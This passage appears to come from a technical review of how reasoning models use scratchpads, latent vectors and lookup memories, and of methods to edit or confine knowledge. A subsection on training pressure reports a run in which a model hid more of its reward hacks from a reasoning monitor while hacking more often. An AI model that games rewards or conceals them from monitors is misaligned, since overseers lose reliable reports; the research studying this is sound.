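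This doesn't explain away the early answers in *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using the same kind of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues, and found the opposite order. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by 23.0. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40.2 points. On questions the model got wrong, this probe usually predicted the model's wrong answer, so it wasn't just recognising correct options.

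The order may have reversed because MMLU mostly tests recall, while the logic puzzles require reasoning. But the model, the probe and the chosen positions also differed, and Han and colleagues' attempt at a matched comparison failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

Even the MMLU result doesn't establish when the model's answer became fixed. For example, if a model's first guess matched its final answer on 90 of 100 questions, a probe that read the first guess perfectly would predict the final answer 90% of the time. That would be true whether the reasoning was mere description or a careful check that confirmed 90 guesses and corrected ten. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at the questions where the guess was wrong, or stop the reasoning and see what is lost.

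### Scratchpads without words

In some models, the scratchpad contains vectors instead of words. A *latent reasoning model* feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would pick a token. The Coconut design gradually replaces written steps with these vectors during training, and the CODI design trains the vectors to take the place of a written solution. A vector can carry much more information than a single word, but people need a decoder to read it.

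Coconut's designers argued that its vectors hold several possible paths through a problem at once and gradually narrow them down. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the measurements with comparison models. One followed the same training plan as Coconut but replaced the vectors that Coconut feeds back with fixed, learned placeholder tokens, much like the pause tokens of 2024. It showed the same apparent search through paths, so the pattern can't come from feeding vectors back.

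They then removed the vectors or placeholders from the trained models, all built on GPT-2 small, and measured the percentage of correct answers. The graph task requires following a chain of links, and the arithmetic task uses school word problems.

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
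| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Written reasoning | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |

Coconut didn't need its vectors for the graph task. Training with them had apparently adjusted the weights so that Coconut could solve the problem directly, and better than the model that wrote out its steps. But Coconut did rely on the vectors for arithmetic, where removing them reduced its accuracy by almost four-fifths.

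Only the version with mixed training stages did better at arithmetic without its vectors. Its training kept returning to other stages, and the earlier ones contain written steps. It may have gone back to writing out its steps, since it scored 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of the model trained to do that.

Removing the vectors shows only whether a model can work without them, so Aswal and colleagues also used causal tracing. They ran each model on a different problem and restored the vectors from the original problem. On the graph task, this barely brought back the original answer. On arithmetic, restoring all the vectors together brought back more of the original output than restoring the prompt did, in both versions of Coconut and in CODI.

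Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested in chess whether a model relies more on such vectors after reinforcement learning, which generates several attempts and favours the ones that score well. Kshirsagar trained a version of Qwen3-14B to think in vectors and then rewarded it for good legal moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in words. The model's answers also stopped including checkmates that didn't exist, but it didn't get better at finding the strongest move.

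Kshirsagar then altered the vectors, both before and after the reinforcement learning. Replacing them with one fixed vector for every chess position made no detectable difference, nor did adding random noise of matching size. Removing them did a little harm. Only replacing them with zeros did severe harm, cutting the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it.

The fixed vector is the most informative test, because it contains nothing about the board. If it works as well as the real vectors, the model isn't using the real ones to keep track of the position, at least when it picks a legal move. The collapse with zeros adds little, since a vector of zeros is unlike anything in the network's training and could disrupt it in many ways. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement is in the weights. In one sense this is true of any training, since training changes only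 the weights. The more specific finding is that the improved weights work without the content of the scratchpad.

These models are small or do badly at their task, but much larger ones may be starting to use similar techniques. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Less of a model's computation has to appear in text when it can take more steps without writing.

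### Training pressure on the text

Training can also change what a scratchpad contains without stopping the behaviour that the scratchpad should reveal. Google found an example in reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to a high score without properly doing the task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure directly on the written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in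 mentions.

The 61% figure makes the concealment look more complete than it was. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

unmentioned at the start: 11.2% of 100 ≈ 11

unmentioned at the end: 36.4% of 126 ≈ 46

mentioned at the start: 100 − 11 = 89

mentioned at the end: 126 − 46 = 80

On this rough estimate, unmentioned hacks quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but apparently in fewer or different words. A monitor that searched for certain terms would have shown a large improvement even though hacking became more common during the run.

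If training penalises mentions of a shortcut, a model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Taking the shortcut still earns a high score on the task, so training favours taking it without mentioning it. The model can do this easily if the text only described the shortcut. If the model needed the written steps to find the shortcut, it would have to keep them in some form, perhaps in wording the grader doesn't recognise, as in the Catalan program that adds 10 to every number. The figures don't show which of these happened.

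Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

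## Lookup memories built into the network

In 2026, large models began to use memory modules, which are trained lookup tables inside the network. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has memory modules called Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, according to *Let the Gate Decide*. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model with 125 billion weights in its main network and 51 billion more in tables. Developers adopted these tables for efficiency, but if the tables also hold a model's facts, a developer could correct or delete a fact there without changing the rest of the network.

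### How a phrase becomes an address

Before it looks up a phrase, Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, so "Varga" and "varga" count as the same token. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens and the last three as *n-grams* (runs of n tokens).

A table with a row for every possible n-gram would be impossibly large, so Engram calculates a row number with a hash function, which turns any n-gram into a number within a fixed range:

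z = φ(g), e = E[z]

Here g is the n-gram, φ the hash function, z the row number, E the table and e the vector in that row.

For a small invented example, suppose that "Ilse" is token 412, "Varga" is token 905 and the table has 1,009 rows. The hash function multiplies each token number by a fixed constant, here 3 and 5. It then compares the two results in binary and keeps a 1 wherever their digits differ, an operation called XOR. The remainder after dividing by the number of rows is the address:

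412 × 3 = 1,236 and 905 × 5 = 4,525

1,236 XOR 4,525 = 5,497

5,497 = 5 × 1,009 + 452

"Ilse Varga" therefore leads to row 452. Some unrelated phrases, perhaps "copper kettle", will lead there too. To limit the effect of such collisions, Engram looks up each n-gram in eight tables with different hash functions. With constants of 7 and 11 and a table of 1,013 rows, for example, "Ilse Varga" leads to row 544, and "copper kettle" probably leads to a different row. Engram uses two lengths of n-gram with eight tables for each, so it retrieves 16 rows per position and joins them into one long vector.

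So that the network can ignore rows that don't suit the context, two trained matrices turn the joined vector into a key k and a value v. A gate α then compares the key with h, the vector in the residual stream at that position:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 2 gives a gate of 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The module adds αv to the stream, plus a small adjustment based on earlier lookups. In examples that Cheng and colleagues inspected, the gate opened at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way".

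Looking up rows by the most recent tokens limits where the table can help. At the end of "Ilse Varga was born in", the last three tokens are "was born in", so the model reads the same rows whoever the sentence is about. It has to read anything the table holds about Varga at her name, and attention then has to carry that information to later tokens. If a text calls her "she" or "Varga Ilse", the model reads different rows.

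Other designs avoid this dependence on wording. *Lngram v2* (2026) computes its addresses from the network's activations. It converts each vector into short strings of bits and looks up sequences of those strings. Two wordings that produce similar activations could then lead to the same rows.

### Silencing the table

Cheng and colleagues tested what Engram's table does by suppressing its output in a trained model. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29–44% of its original score, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. On reading comprehension, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, it kept 81–93%. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

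The experiment shows that the model needs its table to answer factual questions as it normally does, but it is weaker evidence that the table stores the answers. Cheng and colleagues warn that silencing the table puts the network in a state it never encountered in training. The later layers learned to work on vectors that include the table's contribution, so without it they may fail to retrieve facts stored in their own weights.

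The table may mainly help the network recognise names. By one measure of similarity, layer 5 of the Engram model resembles roughly layer 12 of a comparable model without a table, so the lookup seems to replace several layers of early processing. If the table only identifies Ilse Varga and a later feed-forward layer supplies the birthplace, "Tárnok", silencing the table would still prevent the correct answer, even though the table never contained it. Early attention in Qwen models raised the same problem. Reading comprehension would suffer less whether the table stored the birthplace or only identified the person, because attention can copy the answer from the passage.

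A network can depend on a lookup module without using it to look up content. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) describes trained image generators that needed their Engram module but didn't use its addresses to select content. Every version with the module also produced worse images than a plain model with the same number of weights. Text models could well be different, since names and set phrases recur word for word, but a large drop in performance after silencing the module isn't enough to show that they use it for lookup.

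### Twins without a table

Cheng and colleagues also trained a comparison model with no lookup table. It and the Engram model each had 26.7 billion weights and were trained on the same text in the same order. The Engram model had 5.7 billion of its weights in the table, and the comparison model had extra feed-forward experts instead. A third model had a larger table and more weights in total.

| Test | No table | 5.7B table | 18.5B table |
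|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| TriviaQA in Chinese | 74.8 | 76.3 | 77.9 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

The twin did nearly as well on TriviaQA, so a network without a table stores these facts elsewhere. With its table silenced, the Engram model kept 29% of its score, or about 15 points, far below the twin's 48.8. The table also improved reasoning more than recall, which is surprising for a store of facts but expected for a module that reduces the early layers' work. More than tripling the table's size added only one or two points on the recall tests, although Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger table needed more training. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* similarly reports that larger tables kept lowering the loss while benchmark scores levelled off.

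However, the twin doesn't show where the Engram model keeps its facts. Training may have put them in the table because the table was available.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) trained models on Polish texts printed before 1918. Some of the models had a related module called Chorus, with about as many weights as the main network. Kocur then tested the models on 688 questions, each with dozens of possible answers, so guessing would score about 2% or less. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

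| Main network | Plain twin | With Chorus | Phrase tables set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16M weights | 7.6 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| 47M | 12.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| 107M | 16.1 | 21.1 | 4.5 |
| 204M | 23.0 | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| 349M | 23.3 | 24.0 | 6.7 |

The pattern resembles Engram's. Models with their phrase tables set to zero scored lower than their plain counterparts at every size. As the models grew, the plain models' score tripled, while the score of those with zeroed tables hardly changed. Either the larger networks stored most of their facts in the tables, or they couldn't retrieve facts stored elsewhere in the network once the tables were zeroed.

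Results from another model in the same study suggest that lost access explains at least part of the drop. This model's main network had 107 million weights, and its phrase tables were much smaller. A version trained with the rest of the module but no phrase tables predicted text almost equally well (a loss of 3.124 against 3.123) and scored 16.1% on the quiz, compared with 15.3% for the model with tables. Yet setting the tables to zero in the trained model cut its score to 7.3%. Because the tables had improved the model so little, they probably didn't hold half of its facts. More likely, the other layers had adapted to the tables' output, and removing it disrupted recall in general. Each figure comes from a single training run, but repeat runs of the same model differed by at most 3.3 points, much less than the 8-point drop.

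An Engram table doesn't always improve a model. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared models with equal numbers of trainable weights on nine benchmarks, most of which test reading and reasoning. An Engram table raised the average score from 51.95 to 52.43 in models with 2.8 billion weights, but lowered it from 45.62 to 45.03 in models with 0.92 billion. Their own method fills much of the table beforehand with another model's vectors for common phrases, three million for each layer that has a table. It averaged 53.86 at the larger size and up to 46.98 at the smaller. With this method, the designers know exactly which phrases have their own row, though a name as rare as Ilse Varga's probably wouldn't be among them.

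### Stored content and the route to it

A lookup needs both the stored content and a working route to it. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, damaged the content and the route separately in small models trained on about 40,000 invented facts. Each model had a memory of 128 small networks, and a trained *router* chose two of them based on the current activations. The table gives the share of single facts that the models could still recall, averaged over five models.

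| What Niu set to zero | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% |
| The memory's combined output | 33% |
| The contents of the 128 networks | 2.0% |
| The router | 1.3% |
| The main network's feed-forward layers | 20.6% |

The router has 98,304 weights, about 0.15% as many as the memory. When Niu set it to zero, all the stored content remained in the memory, but the models could recall almost none of it.

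Recall also depends on how the memory is removed. Setting its combined output to zero and setting its contents to zero both remove the stored information, but the models recalled a third of the facts in one case and almost none in the other. An otherwise identical model with no memory recalled 99.8%, so these facts, too, could have been stored elsewhere in the network.

Tests of single facts can also miss damage. When Niu deleted a random quarter of the memory's contents, the models still recalled 99.7% of the facts, but their accuracy on new questions that combined two facts fell from 81% to 52%. With half deleted, they recalled 79% of the facts and answered 2% of the combined questions correctly.

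### Memories chosen by topic

Apple researchers developed a design in which a text's topic determines which memory the model uses. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups by meaning, then kept splitting each group into 16 until there were four levels. In their main models, each group in the upper three levels has its own block of feed-forward neurons. When the model processes a text, software fetches the blocks for that text's groups and attaches them to a main network called the *anchor*. Training on a document about Hungarian bridges changes the blocks for that document's groups and leaves the blocks for cookery unchanged.

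It also trains the anchor, unless the researchers freeze the anchor's weights, in which case new information can go only into the memory. With a frozen anchor of 160 million weights, fetched memories raised the average score on tests of specific knowledge from 34.1% to 39.2%. A generic block of the same size, trained on text of every kind, raised it only to 34.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from fetching the right block, not from having more weights.

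The researchers also added memories to frozen models from other companies and tested them on the atomic numbers of elements. Gemma 3 270M scored 1.7% without the memory and 49.2% with it. Llama 3.2 1B scored 96.6% both with and without the memory, so it already had almost all the answers in its ordinary weights, and deleting the added memory would not remove them.

Pouransari and colleagues tested whether a model with an anchor of 410 million weights depends on particular memory blocks by cutting off access to the best-matching sixteenth of its memory bank. Its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. This is better evidence of storage than the Engram ablation because the network was in a more familiar state. Its anchor had used the generic block one time in 17 during training. In a separate check, models that fetched the wrong blocks still did at least as well overall as models with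 no memory.

The remaining 20% could come from the anchor, from other blocks or from guessing. The test was also very coarse, since a sixteenth of this bank is nearly 800 million weights and there are only 118 elements. Deleting that much to remove a few facts would probably also remove a great deal of unrelated knowledge.

### Editing only the table

If a table controls a model's answers, a developer might correct a fact by changing only the table. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this with LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion weights in tables for phrases of two to four tokens. This model averages the vectors it fetches with the token's own vector before the first block, without the gate that Engram uses.

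To change Varga's birthplace from Tárnok to Győr, their method would take three steps:

1. The model writes up to four other ways to ask for her birthplace.
2. An optimiser searches for one vector, δ, that makes "Győr" likely for all the wordings when software adds it to the memory vector at the end of her name.
3. The method spreads δ over the phrases that end at her name, such as "Ilse Varga" and "engineer Ilse Varga".

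In the third step, it chooses a change u for each phrase by minimising

Σ |sum of the changes a wording activates − δ|² + Σ λ |u|²

The first sum covers the wordings and the second covers the phrases. The penalty λ is larger for short and common phrases, because changing those would affect more unrelated text.

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts. The edits succeeded on 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of reworded ones. Accuracy on related prompts about other subjects fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, so the old answer may still be fairly likely.

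Some edits failed on new wordings because the network looks up these memories by wording. About 2% of the new wordings contained none of the phrases edited for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures. When the researchers edited with the original prompt alone, the edits succeeded on only 75.0% of new wordings.

As with ROME, these edits show that the table can control the answer, but not that it held the original fact, because the search for δ can return any vector that makes the rest of the network output "Győr".

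EngramEdit also erases nothing. It stores its changes as separate vectors, which software adds to the unchanged rows. When Cai and colleagues switched off the added vectors for a fact, the model again favoured the old answer on average. Switching off the same number of unrelated vectors made no difference. The model evidently uses the added vectors and still contains the old fact, which could be in the original rows, the main network or both. To find out, a tester would have to overwrite the original rows for every phrase that names Varga, then check whether "Tárnok" can still be recovered. EngramEdit might be good enough for the archive's correction, but it wouldn't satisfy a demand to erase her birthplace.

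Edits to the table helped much less with questions that combine several facts. On two-step questions from the MQuAKE test, the edited model answered 9.5% correctly when it had to reply at once and 36.9% when it could reason in writing first. The way the table finds its rows probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a developer changes Varga's birthplace to Győr, changes the name of Győr's mayor, and then asks who is mayor of the town where Varga was born. The new mayor's name is in rows that the model reads only when "Győr" appears in the text. A model that answers at once never writes "Győr", so it never reads those rows.

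The router in Niu's models responds to activations, so it works without a written name. Successful edits in these models carried over to 71–96% of two-step questions, depending on the training run, compared with 0–30% in models without a memory. But Niu's models were trained only on invented facts and questions of this kind, so the contrast with EngramEdit can't be attributed to addressing alone.

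### When a lookup does harm

A lookup can also spoil an answer the model would otherwise get right. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added lookup memories to Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on biology and chemistry. On questions about laboratory protocols, memory raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 46% to 53% but left Qwen3's at 60%. In lightly finetuned versions of Qwen3, memory lowered accuracy on the same questions from 60% to 39%.

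Bi and colleagues then built a router that decides from features of the question whether to use the memory, in which layers and how strongly. On chemistry questions that test understanding, it brought Qwen3 to 69%, compared with 52–61% for the four versions without a router. On the protocol questions it reached 61%, which avoided the harm but hardly improved on the original model. For putting the steps of a protocol in order, always using the memory worked slightly better than the router (43% against 41%). The researchers tuned the router separately for each task and model, so it might not work as well on new kinds of question.

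## Training that confines knowledge to chosen weights

Giving a network a lookup table doesn't stop its other weights from learning the same facts. Gradient routing addresses this by masking gradients so that a given text can change only chosen weights. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, apply the mask at chosen connections during backpropagation. The network still uses all its weights to predict the text, even when the text can change only a small share of them.

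In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and masked gradients wherever it had to predict the word "California". In layers 6 to 18, training on those predictions could update only the weights that write to one number in the residual stream. They did not mask gradients for any other word, but that number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

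A test on a larger model shows how hard it is to separate such a region. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the neurons raised the loss on a set of biology papers by 1.69, but raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. The expected larger increase on biology appeared only after they had repaired the model with some ordinary text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. The loss was then 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

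### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, for removing a whole subject from a model:

1. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every block for the target subject.
2. They sort the training text into target text, general text and text without a reliable label.
3. On target text, the whole network makes the prediction. The program computes every gradient, then discards those for the weights outside the reserved part.
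4. On general text, the program sets the reserved weights to zero during the prediction, so the other weights have to manage without them.
5. On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual.
6. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero for good.

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Changes reserved weights | Changes other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | On | Yes | No |
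| Unlabelled | On | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as general | Off | No | Yes |

Cloud and colleagues instead mask the gradients of activations. This stops the training signal from reaching earlier layers through the masked neurons, which disrupts learning. Target text can also still change the matrix that turns a layer's neuron activations into its output. Discarding the gradients of the weights avoids both problems.

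### A measure of leakage

The method is weakest on unlabelled text, such as the railway footnote about Varga, which can still change any weight in the network. To measure the effect, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and withheld the labels from part of the Spanish text.

Their measure of leakage asks how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish equally well. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same loss as the masked model after deletion:

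leakage = Spanish tokens the ordinary model needs / unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model saw 144 million such tokens but scored like an ordinary model that had seen 965,000:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter that discards labelled Spanish text has 100% leakage by definition, because the model trains normally on any Spanish text the filter misses.

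This measure is narrower than leakage as defined earlier. It compares average predictions, so it can't show whether a particular fact, such as one birthplace in one footnote, is still in the remaining weights. The figure of 0.7% may also be too low, because deleting weights can raise the loss by distorting the scores of some tokens, even if the knowledge survives. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by adjusting the scores after deletion, but not when they measured leakage. The figure could instead be too high, because labelled Spanish could still train the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network, and those vectors survive the deletion.

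Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabelled. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The improvement didn't come from reserving more heads and neurons, since their number stayed the same. But the larger models also trained on more text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of extra training. The trend is encouraging, though commercial models are much larger than 64 million weights.

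### Absorption

Unlabelled Spanish text could have changed any weight, so something must have kept most of it from training the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Labelled text first trains the reserved weights to recognise useful patterns. Those weights then help predict similar unlabelled text, so the other weights have less error to correct.

The training push on the score of the correct next word equals one minus the probability the model gives that word. Suppose the general weights alone would give the next Spanish word a probability of 0.2, and the reserved weights raise it to 0.9. The push then falls from 0.8 to 0.1 for every weight in the network.

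Absorption requires the reserved weights to be active while the network processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, a design in which target and general text pass through separate feed-forward layers. Unlabelled target text went through the general layers, so those layers learned the target subject. When some target stories were unlabelled, deleting the target layers improved predictions on target stories.

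Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a finished model. They ran single stories through it without any masking and measured

relative push = size of the gradient / size of the weights

Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did, and larger than they produced in the general weights. However, the general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages. A large gradient doesn't necessarily teach the network Spanish, since its direction matters too, but this result only partly supports absorption, and the low leakage is better evidence. The model had also been trained with complete labels, so the test doesn't show what happens early in training, before the reserved weights have specialised.

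### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues also tested the method on real articles with imperfect labels. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. An automatic classifier gave each article a single topic, so an article labelled as medicine or history could still contain biology.

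They compared the result with two filtered models. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To compare losses, they worked out how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well, so 5% means the model did as well as an ordinary one trained with 95% of the compute. The last column gives how many finetuning steps each model needed to predict biology as well as the ordinary model.

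| Model | Compute lost, general subjects | Compute lost, related subjects | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking | 5% | 38% | 350 |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 325 |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 350 |
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | – | – | 50 |

After deletion, the masked model had lost 99% on biology, compared with 95–96% for the filtered models. It also lost 5% or 6% on general subjects, depending on the calculation. The filtered models gained on those subjects because they were trained on more general articles in place of the ones removed. The masked model lost much more on related subjects, so the general figure would understate the loss for someone who needs the model for medicine.

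The masked model was also poor at biology before the deletion, with 85% of the compute lost. The reserved weights had therefore never learned the subject well, which explains part of the removal's apparent success. This matters if a developer wants to offer the full model to trusted researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. Shilov and colleagues got closer to that aim by reserving 256 neurons and letting biology text change some of the shared weights. Their model lost 30% of the compute on biology before the deletion and 88% after it.

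### Relearning as a test

How quickly a model relearns a deleted subject is evidence of how much of it remains in the weights. Finetuning takes less text to restore access to knowledge of biology that was only blocked than to teach it again after it is gone. RMU, which disrupts a finished model's internal activity on the target subject, did badly on this test: the altered model recovered in 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology text, while the masked model needed 92 million tokens.

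A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly, so the right comparison is with a model of similar ability that never learned the subject. Shilov and colleagues therefore stopped training the filtered models early, when they matched the masked model on general knowledge. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. But its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had hidden some of the knowledge instead of removing it.

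Even a network that needs 350 steps to recover its biology could still hold a few facts in its general weights, because the score is an average over many articles. The finetuning text also teaches biology, so the score doesn't separate what the model just learned from what it already knew. Retraining on some facts and testing others, as in the unlearning research described earlier, would be a more precise test.

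### The objection from Memorization Sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, argue that forcing knowledge into separate weights harms the model and doesn't make the knowledge easy to remove. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times each in a training set with 20,000 other stories. The repeated stories could change only a reserved group of neurons in each feed-forward layer, and the other stories could change only the rest. The resulting model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions worse still, and this damage grew with further training.

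Some of the harm probably comes from reserving so much of the text. The repeated stories made up 12,800 of 32,800 training examples, so the general neurons couldn't learn from 39% of the text. In the Wikipedia test, biology made up only 3.7%. The repeated stories were also the same kind of text as the others, and just as useful for learning ordinary language.

The damage from deletion has another cause, which Ghosal and colleagues call *co-adaptation*. Suppose a word should get a score of 10 and the reserved neurons add 3 to it. The general neurons learn to supply the other 7. Deleting the reserved neurons lowers the score to 7, even though the reserved neurons never trained on that text. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple linear network, even when each example can change only the neurons assigned to it.

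Selective masking addresses co-adaptation by switching the reserved weights off while the network learns from general text. A later experiment supports this approach. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module of neurons for each target subject to every feed-forward layer, and can vary how often a module is also on during general training. They score a model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss. A score of 1 means the model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through training.

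When the modules were always off during general training, the network scored 0.98 on general stories after they were deleted. When one was always on, it scored only 0.79. Co-adaptation therefore does occur, but keeping the modules off during general training can avoid it. However, switching a module on after such training lowered the general score to 0.87. When a module was on for roughly half of the general text, the score was about 0.93, whether the modules were later deleted or one was switched on.

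The objection about generalisation is harder to answer. A strict mask prevents the shared weights from learning anything from target text, including grammar and useful background. Roland and colleagues' method can let target text change the shared weights some of the time. They measured the effect on a small model trained on children's stories, where the subjects were story topics such as alien encounters.

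| Score | Target text never changes shared weights | Target text always does |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Subjects whose module stays on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Deleted subjects | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Deleted subjects after finetuning on them | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Everything improves together, including the knowledge the developer wants to remove. The newer methods let a developer choose a point on this trade-off, but they don't eliminate it.

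*Memorization Sinks* proposes an alternative in which every text changes a shared set of neurons. Each text also switches on its own fixed selection from a pool of "sink" neurons, which are off for most other texts. The shared neurons repeatedly learn the details of a text and forget them as other texts overwrite them. Other texts interfere less with the sink neurons, so the details accumulate there, while patterns common to many texts build up in the shared neurons. Deleting the whole pool should then remove the details.

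This preserved general ability much better than strict masking did, but removal was incomplete. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorised stories and the loss on new ones, so up to half of the advantage from memorising could remain in the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues tested a similar version of their own method and found a worse trade-off than with full masking. But it didn't give each text its own selection of neurons, which is the main idea of the sink design, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

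### Knowledge that subjects share

No choice of weights can fully separate subjects that depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If that biology stays in the shared weights, a model can still use it to help make a weapon, but removing it makes the model less useful for medicine. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studies this overlap by applying selective masking in only some training steps, to produce models with different degrees of overlap between subjects. It reports that unlearning does more damage to other knowledge when the overlap is greater.

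Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, define the target by its source instead of its subject. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and assigned each article its own selection of 100 sink neurons from a pool of 8,000 in every layer. Two articles share 1.25 of these neurons on average (100 × 100 / 8,000), although each neuron is assigned to about 75,000 articles.

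To "unlearn" an article, they used the sinks of the most similar other article instead of its own. They then compared the probability the model assigned to the right answer with the probabilities it assigned to plausible wrong ones. Facts found only in the removed article mostly disappeared, while facts found in several articles survived. The results matched those of a model retrained without the article, which is the comparison this kind of test needs. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the model relearned the text at about the same rate as a model trained without the books. A conventional unlearning method failed within 10 finetuning steps.

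This is impressive, but it falls short of erasure in two ways. The tests switched an article's neurons off without deleting anything, so someone with the weights could switch them on again. Ghosal and colleagues say that a developer could set the neurons to zero permanently, which should do little harm to other articles, but they didn't test this. A fact can also survive because another source repeats it. If Varga's encyclopedia entry and the railway history both give her birthplace, removing the entry is supposed to leave "Tárnok" in the model. That suits a publisher who withdraws an article, but a person who wants the fact erased would need the developer to find every source that contains it.

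### Larger models

Roland and colleagues also ran the main test at larger scale. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the text, a much smaller share than biology had in the Wikipedia test. At every size, deleting modules gave nearly the same results as leaving the corresponding text out of training.

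Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the deleted subjects, but Roland and colleagues note in a summary of the work that they were still better at these subjects than smaller ones. The filtered models followed the same pattern, so the remaining ability need not come from leakage, since a model can learn a good deal about predicting virology papers from other scientific text.

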